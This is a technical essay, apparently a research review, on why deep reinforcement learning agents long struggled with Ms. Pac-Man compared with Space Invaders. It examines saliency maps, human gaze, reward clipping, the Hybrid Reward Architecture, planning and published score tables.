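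Real maps are more spread out, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still make failure states look more human-like in any game where enemies kill by touch. This makes the improvement in Ms. Pac-Man less convincing. The worse match in Montezuma's Revenge is harder to attribute to this effect, which should often have improved the match there.

The right control would pair each capture with a narrow escape, an ordinary frame in which a ghost was equally close and approaching from the same side but Ms. Pac-Man got away. If the match with human gaze is just as good in the escapes, the improvement only reflects how close the ghost is. If the match is better in the captures, something else must explain the difference.

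The last frame before a capture may also come too late to show the mistake. If Ms. Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts, no move can save her, so her capture doesn't show that the agent chose badly in that frame, even if it was attending to both ghosts. It may have entered the corridor two seconds earlier because it overlooked a distant ghost, and noticed it only when it was close. Guo and colleagues' method would classify this as a bad choice, although it began as a failure to see.

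Guo and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that trained PPO agents usually ignore everything around Ms. Pac-Man at the moment of capture. But it doesn't show that the agents took proper account of the ghosts when they could still have escaped, so it doesn't settle how they fail at the game. Atrey and colleagues' test in Amidar is another reason for caution, because an enemy's brightness on the map was a poor guide to its distance.

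### Human gaze is not a universal standard

Guo and colleagues found that agents' attention departed from human gaze when they failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, but they found the opposite in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. They didn't study failures in Space Invaders. An appendix lists a cut-off score of 2,000 for that game's late-game screens, but the paper gives no results for them, so we can't use it to compare failures in Space Invaders with those in Ms. Pac-Man.

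An agent can also play well while attending to more of the screen than people look at. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a strong Breakout agent. The paper therefore introduces a training method that penalises an agent for neglecting places where people look, but not for also attending elsewhere.

The diagnosis can even change with how researchers summarise the same agent's attention. Lorenz and colleagues averaged where their CR-Eyes agent looked early in Seaquest. They concluded that it had identified its own character as important but couldn't turn this into good play, which sounds like a failure of choosing. But the sequence of its looks shows that it often missed its character and approaching enemies, which points to a failure of seeing.

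### Giving the agent the positions

Another approach is to remove most of the difficulty of seeing and check whether the agent still fails. *OCAtari* (2023) describes software that reads objects' positions from the console's memory. In the paper's tests on eight games, PPO agents trained on the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames did at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

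If an agent is given every ghost's position and still runs into ghosts, the cause can't be a failure to find them in the picture. The agent could still have learned to ignore the positions, so this test rules out only one kind of failure. A list of moving objects also leaves out the walls and pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, so an agent could play worse with the list for reasons unrelated to ghosts.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that agents given objects instead of raw pixels coped better with changes to a game's appearance, but still relied on shortcuts when the way the game worked was changed. Improving an agent's input therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn a better strategy.

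### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps would help a researcher find out why an agent keeps getting caught by ghosts:

1. Save the last five seconds before each of at least 100 captures, along with the state of the game at every decision.
2. Go back from each capture and try other moves, to find the last point at which the agent could still have escaped. Look for the mistake there or earlier.
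3. Check that the ghost is visible in the picture the agent received, after all the preprocessing.
4. Move the ghost to another corridor and let the game draw the new screen. For an agent with memory, replay the preceding second with the ghost in its new place. Record any change in the agent's action probabilities or Q-values.
5. If moving the ghost makes no difference, train a probe to read the ghost's position from the network. If the probe fails, the network has probably lost the information. If it succeeds, the network has the information but isn't using it.
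6. If the outputs do change but the agent still makes the fatal move, look for the cause in how it chooses. For example, it may value a nearby pellet too highly or fail to anticipate where the ghost will go.
7. Repeat the test with narrow escapes in which the ghost was equally close, to check that the result is specific to failures.

A saliency map is most useful before step 4, because it can suggest which object to move.

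## What makes Ms. Pac-Man harder than Space Invaders

Saliency maps haven't shown whether agents overlook the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man or take account of them and choose badly. Researchers can also look for the cause by changing the agent. If altering one part makes the score jump, that part was probably holding the agent back. Since 2015 they have altered the training method, the network, the rewards and the input picture, and the best agents now beat people at both Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

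### Later scores

Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, compare agents that each trained on 200 million frames, about as many as DQN used in 2015. Their own agent, BTR + RISE, adds a memory to BTR, an improved version of Rainbow. Dreamer-v3 trains inside a learned model of the game, and MEME is a faster successor to Agent57. The paper *Agent57* (2020) gives scores for Agent57 and for MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead before each move.

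The percentages are human-normalised scores, calculated with the human scores that both papers list (about 6,952 for Ms. Pac-Man and 1,669 for Space Invaders).

| Agent | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3,432 (47%) | 1,798 (109%) |
| Rainbow | 3,989 (55%) | 4,455 (283%) |
| BTR + RISE | 12,923 (190%) | 46,231 (3,030%) |
| Dreamer-v3 | 24,079 (358%) | 15,005 (977%) |
| MEME | 25,159 (374%) | 26,243 (1,716%) |
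| Agent57 | 63,994 (959%) | 48,681 (3,191%) |
| MuZero | 243,401 (3,659%) | 74,335 (4,878%) |

Agents no longer fail at Ms. Pac-Man, though BTR + RISE would still reach only 82% of the 15,693 points that the professional tester scored in 2015. Every agent in the table still has a higher percentage at Space Invaders than at Ms. Pac-Man. MuZero's two percentages are fairly close, while BTR + RISE's differ by a factor of 16. Percentages this far above 100 are a rough guide, because they depend heavily on how many points a game offers to a player who stays alive. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists a human record of 290,090 at Ms. Pac-Man, and MuZero's score is 84% of that.

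The two highest Ms. Pac-Man scores, from Agent57 and MuZero, come from an easier test. Both agents began each game with a random wait of up to 30 steps, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes for MuZero. But *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) points out that Ms. Pac-Man opens with a pause longer than the longest wait, so every game starts from the same position. An agent could then do well partly by repeating a route. A memorised route is much less useful in the tests behind Clark and colleagues' table, where the console sometimes repeated the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one.

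Relative to a human player, some agents seem to do better at Ms. Pac-Man than at Space Invaders. In *MiniZero* (2023), a version of MuZero with a small training budget scored 4,705 at Ms. Pac-Man and 635 at Space Invaders, which are human-normalized scores of 66% and 32%. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 3,348 and 640, or 46% and 32%, for Agent57 after a billion frames, about a ninetieth of its full training. Measured against the 2015 tester, however, one agent does slightly worse at Ms. Pac-Man and the other clearly worse, so the result depends on which human they are compared with.

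The choice of human also affects the 2015 result at Space Invaders. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first version of DQN scored 581 at the game, against 3,690 for a human expert. Its human-normalised score was 11%, about as low as the later result at Ms. Pac-Man. The paper attributed this to the need for a strategy that extends over long time scales. DQN beat a human at Space Invaders two years later, but it had trained for much longer and the human scored less than half as much as the 2013 expert. Measured against that expert, the 2015 agent's human-normalised score would have been about 51%.

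Recent work on hard Atari games mostly concerns games other than Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests its agent on ten others, chosen for difficult exploration or long delays before reward.

### Objects that vanish before the network sees them

In the 2013 work on DQN, the agent received only every fourth frame. The shots in Space Invaders blink, so at that spacing they were missing from the agent's input and it couldn't avoid them. Suppose the console draws a shot only on even-numbered frames. An agent that receives every fourth frame (1, 5, 9, 13) never gets a picture of the shot, while one that receives every third frame (1, 4, 7, 10) gets it half the time. The researchers therefore used every third frame for Space Invaders alone. The 2015 version solved the problem for all games by combining each frame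 with the one before.

The best-documented loss of information affected Space Invaders, and the researchers had fixed it by the time DQN did well at that game, so it can't explain why DQN did worse at Ms. Pac-Man.

Greyscale pictures are a more plausible problem for Ms. Pac-Man, because players use colour to tell which ghosts are edible. A red of (200, 72, 72) and a blue of (66, 114, 194) have a brightness of about 110 and 109 out of 255, so a dangerous ghost and an edible one drawn in those shades would look nearly identical in grey. The agent would have to use other clues, such as whether a power pill has just disappeared.

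Van Seijen and colleagues trained one A3C agent on ordinary pixels and another on input that showed Ms. Pac-Man, the pellets, the dangerous ghosts, the blue ghosts and the fruit in separate layers. The second agent could not confuse the two kinds of ghost, yet it scored 2,423 against the pixel agent's 2,168. From varied starting positions it scored lower than the pixel agent, 589 against 626.

Van Seijen and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they conclude that the difficulty of Ms. Pac-Man has nothing to do with learning from pixels. The layers they gave the second agent didn't show the walls or which way each ghost was heading, and they combined power pills with ordinary pellets, so the agent gained some information and lost some. In the object-masking work by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, PPO agents more than doubled their score when each type of object had its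 own layer, so a clearer picture can evidently help some agents.

But agents can do well without colour, as Agent57 did with grey pictures. BTR + RISE received the same input format as DQN, four stacked grey pictures of 84 × 84 pixels, and scored nearly four times as much. A better network and training method could therefore score much higher with the same input.

A saliency map is a poor tool for finding losses like these. If a shot is missing from the agent's input, the map is dark there, and when laid over the original screen it looks as if the agent ignored the shot. Looking at the processed picture would show that the shot was missing. With grey ghosts, the map could be bright on a ghost that the agent mistakes for the wrong kind. To check, a researcher could redraw an edible ghost in a dangerous ghost's colour, change nothing else, and see whether the Q-values change.

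### What a ghost is worth after clipping

DQN's training clips every gain in score to 1, although the rewards in Ms. Pac-Man differ enormously in size. The last column of the table shows a gentler way of shrinking large numbers, which Agent57 uses and which Lintunen and Machado describe as an alternative to clipping:

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

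where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.001 in Agent57.

| Object | Points | Clipped | Shrunk with $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet | 10 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Power pill | 50 | 1 | 6.2 |
| First ghost | 200 | 1 | 13.4 |
| Fourth ghost | 1,600 | 1 | 40.6 |
| Banana | 5,000 | 1 | 74.7 |

These agents apply the formula to their expected total reward rather than to individual rewards, but the effect is similar, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

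Clipping rewards greatly reduces the incentive to eat ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Each maze has about 150 pellets, including the four power pills, worth about 1,660 points in total. Eating all four ghosts on every power pill earns another 12,000. Leaving fruit aside, ghosts then account for 88% of the points. After clipping, they account for 16 of 166 equal rewards, or about 10%. Few players would catch every ghost, but an agent trained on clipped rewards has little reason to try, for example by waiting beside a power pill until the ghosts are close.

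The 2015 scores fit this. DQN scored 2,311 points, about what the pellets in one and a half mazes are worth. The tester scored 15,693 in at most five minutes. Earning that from pellets alone would take more than nine mazes, so most of those points probably came from ghosts and fruit. Rewards in Space Invaders vary much less, so clipping should do less harm there.

Published comparisons also suggest that reward clipping makes Ms. Pac-Man harder, though none isolates its effect in both games. Van Seijen and colleagues collected Ms. Pac-Man scores of 3,210 for Double DQN, which clips rewards, and 4,964 (55% more) for Pop-Art, a Double DQN agent that learns from the real scores and rescales them as it goes. BTR + RISE, which clips rewards, and Agent57, which doesn't, scored about the same at Space Invaders, but Agent57 scored five times as much at Ms. Pac-Man. Agent57 also had hundreds of times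 as much training, which could account for the difference.

Clipping can't be the whole explanation for DQN's result, because BTR + RISE passed 12,000 points with clipped rewards.

A map could help here if it shows amounts as well as locations. A researcher could separately hide an edible ghost within easy reach and a nearby pellet, then compare the drops in the Q-value, as in the object maps of Iyer and colleagues. For an accurate agent trained on clipped rewards, both drops should be at most about 1. If the agent had learned the real scores, hiding the ghost should lower the Q-value at least 20 times as much as hiding the pellet. An ordinary heat map from a single agent would be hard to read this way because brightness also depends on an object's size and the method used to make the map.

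### Splitting the reward by object

In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues designed an agent specifically for Ms. Pac-Man's rewards. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) estimates a value for each object separately and adds the results. For Ms. Pac-Man it works as follows:

1. Software finds every object on the screen and records its position.
2. For each position Ms. Pac-Man has visited, the agent learns a number between 0 and 1 for each move she could make now. The number is higher the sooner she would reach that position if she made the move and then wandered at random.
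3. The agent multiplies the number for each object's position by the object's worth. A pellet counts 10, a power pill 50, an edible ghost 1,000 and a dangerous ghost −1,000.
4. It adds up the results for all the objects and picks the move with the highest total.

In symbols, with $w_k$ as the worth of object $k$ and $G_k$ as the number from step 2,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k w_k \, G_k(s,a).$$

HRA scored 25,304 from the fixed start and 23,770 from varied starts, against 15,693 and 15,375 for the human players. It needed about 150 million frames, while the A3C agents had 800 million.

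The agent also had a lot of help from the researchers, who supplied the identity and position of every object, the value of each kind of object, a separate set of learned numbers for each of the game's four mazes, and a penalty for touching a ghost, which the game itself doesn't impose. But the agent had to discover the reachable positions and the pellets by wandering around.

The penalty probably helped, but other agents can learn to survive without one. BTR + RISE received no signal when it lost a life, and its training episodes continued until the game was over. It still learned to survive long enough to score 12,923.

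HRA is best known for reaching the maximum score of 999,990, after which the counter returns to zero. Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man* presents this as the main result. A special version of the agent achieved it by recording its moves whenever it cleared a level without losing a life, then repeating them the next time it met that level. This method exploits the fixed start, and van Seijen and colleagues state that it doesn't generalise. The 23,770 points from varied starts are much better evidence that the agent could play.

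Van Seijen and colleagues argue that Ms. Pac-Man is hard because one network has to learn a single value function covering an enormous number of situations. They put the number of possible screens at about $10^{77}$, while each of HRA's roughly 1,800 learned functions covers only about a thousand. The larger figure roughly matches a count in which each of ten movable objects can be anywhere on a 40 × 40 grid and each of 150 pellets can be present or absent. That count includes ghosts inside walls, so it is too high. The number of screens also doesn't measure difficulty, because the best move is the same on many of them. For example, a missing pellet in a far corner rarely affects the best move when a ghost is behind Ms. Pac-Man.

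A simpler experiment supports their argument better. An agent had to collect five fruits placed at random in ten possible locations on a 10 × 10 grid. There were no enemies, and the agent received exact positions instead of a picture. With the same network, HRA learned much better than DQN. So a single combined value can be hard to learn even when the agent doesn't have to detect objects or avoid enemies.

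A saliency map shows what a network has learned, not what made the learning hard, so no saliency map of DQN could reveal this cause. Researchers hardly need a map for HRA, because they can read each object's contribution to a move directly from its term in the sum.

### The last few pellets

Ms. Pac-Man gives rewards constantly at the start of a level and rarely at the end. The first version of HRA reached about 10,000 points in training and then got worse. Van Seijen and colleagues examined its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels because the ghosts dominated its choices once few pellets remained.

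Suppose that early in a level, the pellets make going left worth 300 points more than going right, while the ghosts make going right worth 100 points more than going left. The agent goes left and eats. When only three pellets remain, they add just 15 points to going left. The ghosts are no more dangerous than before, but their 100 points now outweigh the pellets' 15, so the agent keeps running away. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything edible to between 0 and 1, however much of it was left, and reducing the weight of a dangerous ghost to −10.

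DQN has no such penalty, so it would struggle for other reasons. With its discount factor of 0.99, a pellet ten seconds away is worth only 22% as much as an immediate one, which gives the agent little incentive to cross the maze. With the 0.997 used by BTR + RISE, the same pellet is worth 64% as much. DQN also rarely cleared a maze, so it had little practice with nearly empty ones.

Space Invaders levels also end with few targets left, and DQN learned that shooting the last alien brings a new screenful. But that alien keeps moving across the screen above the cannon, so the player can wait for it, while Ms. Pac-Man has to travel to each remaining pellet. The difficulty of finishing a level may therefore explain part of the gap between the two games, but the direct evidence comes from HRA, whose values work quite differently from DQN's. Researchers could test this explanation by starting agents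 in mazes with five pellets left and measuring how long they take to finish.

Researchers could detect this by comparing saliency maps from full and nearly empty mazes. In an agent like the first HRA, the ghosts' share of attention should rise as the pellets disappear, even if the ghosts stay at the same distance. The attention profiles that Beylier and colleagues made for Ms. Pac-Man would not show the pellets' share falling, because pellets aren't on their list of objects.

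### Planning a route

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a test of general-purpose vision-language models on 20 Atari games, sorts the games by the main skill they require. It classes Pac-Man, a close relative of Ms. Pac-Man, as route planning, and several shooters similar to Space Invaders as aiming and avoidance. This difference is a plausible explanation for the gap, because a player can dodge a bomb in Space Invaders when it gets close, but in Ms. Pac-Man has to choose a corridor before the ghosts block it.

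An agent can pass the 2015 human score without planning in any strong sense, as HRA did. HRA's rule treats each ghost as if it will stay where it is, and the numbers it uses describe random wandering. It accounts for the maze's layout, since an object behind a wall takes longer to reach, but it never works out a sequence of moves.

Planning may matter more for the highest scores. MuZero, which searches ahead, scored 3.8 times as much as Agent57 at Ms. Pac-Man but only 1.5 times as much at Space Invaders. After 200 million frames, MuZero scored 51,310 points at Ms. Pac-Man, about twice Dreamer-v3's score. These agents differ in many other ways, so search may not explain all of the difference in scores.

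*MiniZero* has a closer comparison, which is evidence against planning as a cause. When one kind of agent ran 18 simulations before each move instead of two, its score fell from 3,892 to 3,798 at Ms. Pac-Man and rose from 749 to 931 at Space Invaders. This doesn't rule planning out, because the scores are low by recent standards and searching ahead in a poor model of the game may not help much. But it shows that adding look-ahead doesn't reliably improve an agent's play at Ms. Pac-Man.

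Van Seijen and colleagues also varied how far ahead HRA looked, using separate discount factors for ghosts and points. A high factor tended to help for ghosts and made less difference for points. Most agents use one factor for both, so its value has to be a compromise. This may be connected with Guo and colleagues' result that a lower factor than usual raised PPO's score.

Saliency maps alone can't show whether an agent is planning a route. We would expect a stretch of corridor to be bright on the map if the agent were planning, but also if it had learned to turn away whenever a ghost appears there. To find evidence of planning, researchers have to look at the order of the agent's moves and at how those moves change when part of the route is closed off.

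### How much the player has to watch

Pac-Man also gives players more to watch at once. Fu and colleagues rate its visual load as high and the load of shooters such as Phoenix and Demon Attack as low. In Krauss and Yairi's maps, players' decisions in Ms. Pac-Man likewise depended on about twice as much of the screen as in Space Invaders. If the amount to watch limits how well agents play, they should play better when someone else selects the important parts for them.

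In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi trained a modern variant of DQN for ten million frames and masked its input with maps learned from human moves. The masks let through 16% of the picture's features on average. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 means no better than random play and 1 means equal to an unmasked agent.

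| Game | Relative score with the human mask |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.69 |
| Riverraid | 1.17 |
| Space Invaders | 1.10 |
| Freeway | 0.99 |
| Seaquest | 0.86 |
| Enduro | 0.79 |

The average is 1.10, a gain that could easily be due to chance ($p$ = 0.238). All of the gain comes from Ms. Pac-Man, since the other five games average 0.98. We would expect this if Ms. Pac-Man overloads an agent and the other games don't. But each agent had only three training runs, and one of the six games will always come out highest, so the result needs repeating with more runs and longer training.

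Masks made from predicted gaze let through the same share of the picture as the masks from human moves but did significantly worse, averaging 0.52. Reversing the human masks, so that agents received mainly what the players' decisions didn't depend on, gave 0.68. Where people look is evidently not the same as what they need to know, and a gaze mask deletes any ghost that a player tracks without looking at it.

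Human gaze data has helped agents that copy human moves more, but it barely raised their scores at Space Invaders in tests by Zhang and colleagues, or at ordinary Ms. Pac-Man in tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues.

Of the proposed causes, saliency maps are best suited to measuring this one, because they show directly how widely an agent's attention is spread. They don't show whether that spread hurts its play. An agent that attends to all four ghosts may be distracted by the distant ones, or it may be keeping an escape route open. A researcher could test this by masking the distant ghosts and checking whether the agent gets caught more often.
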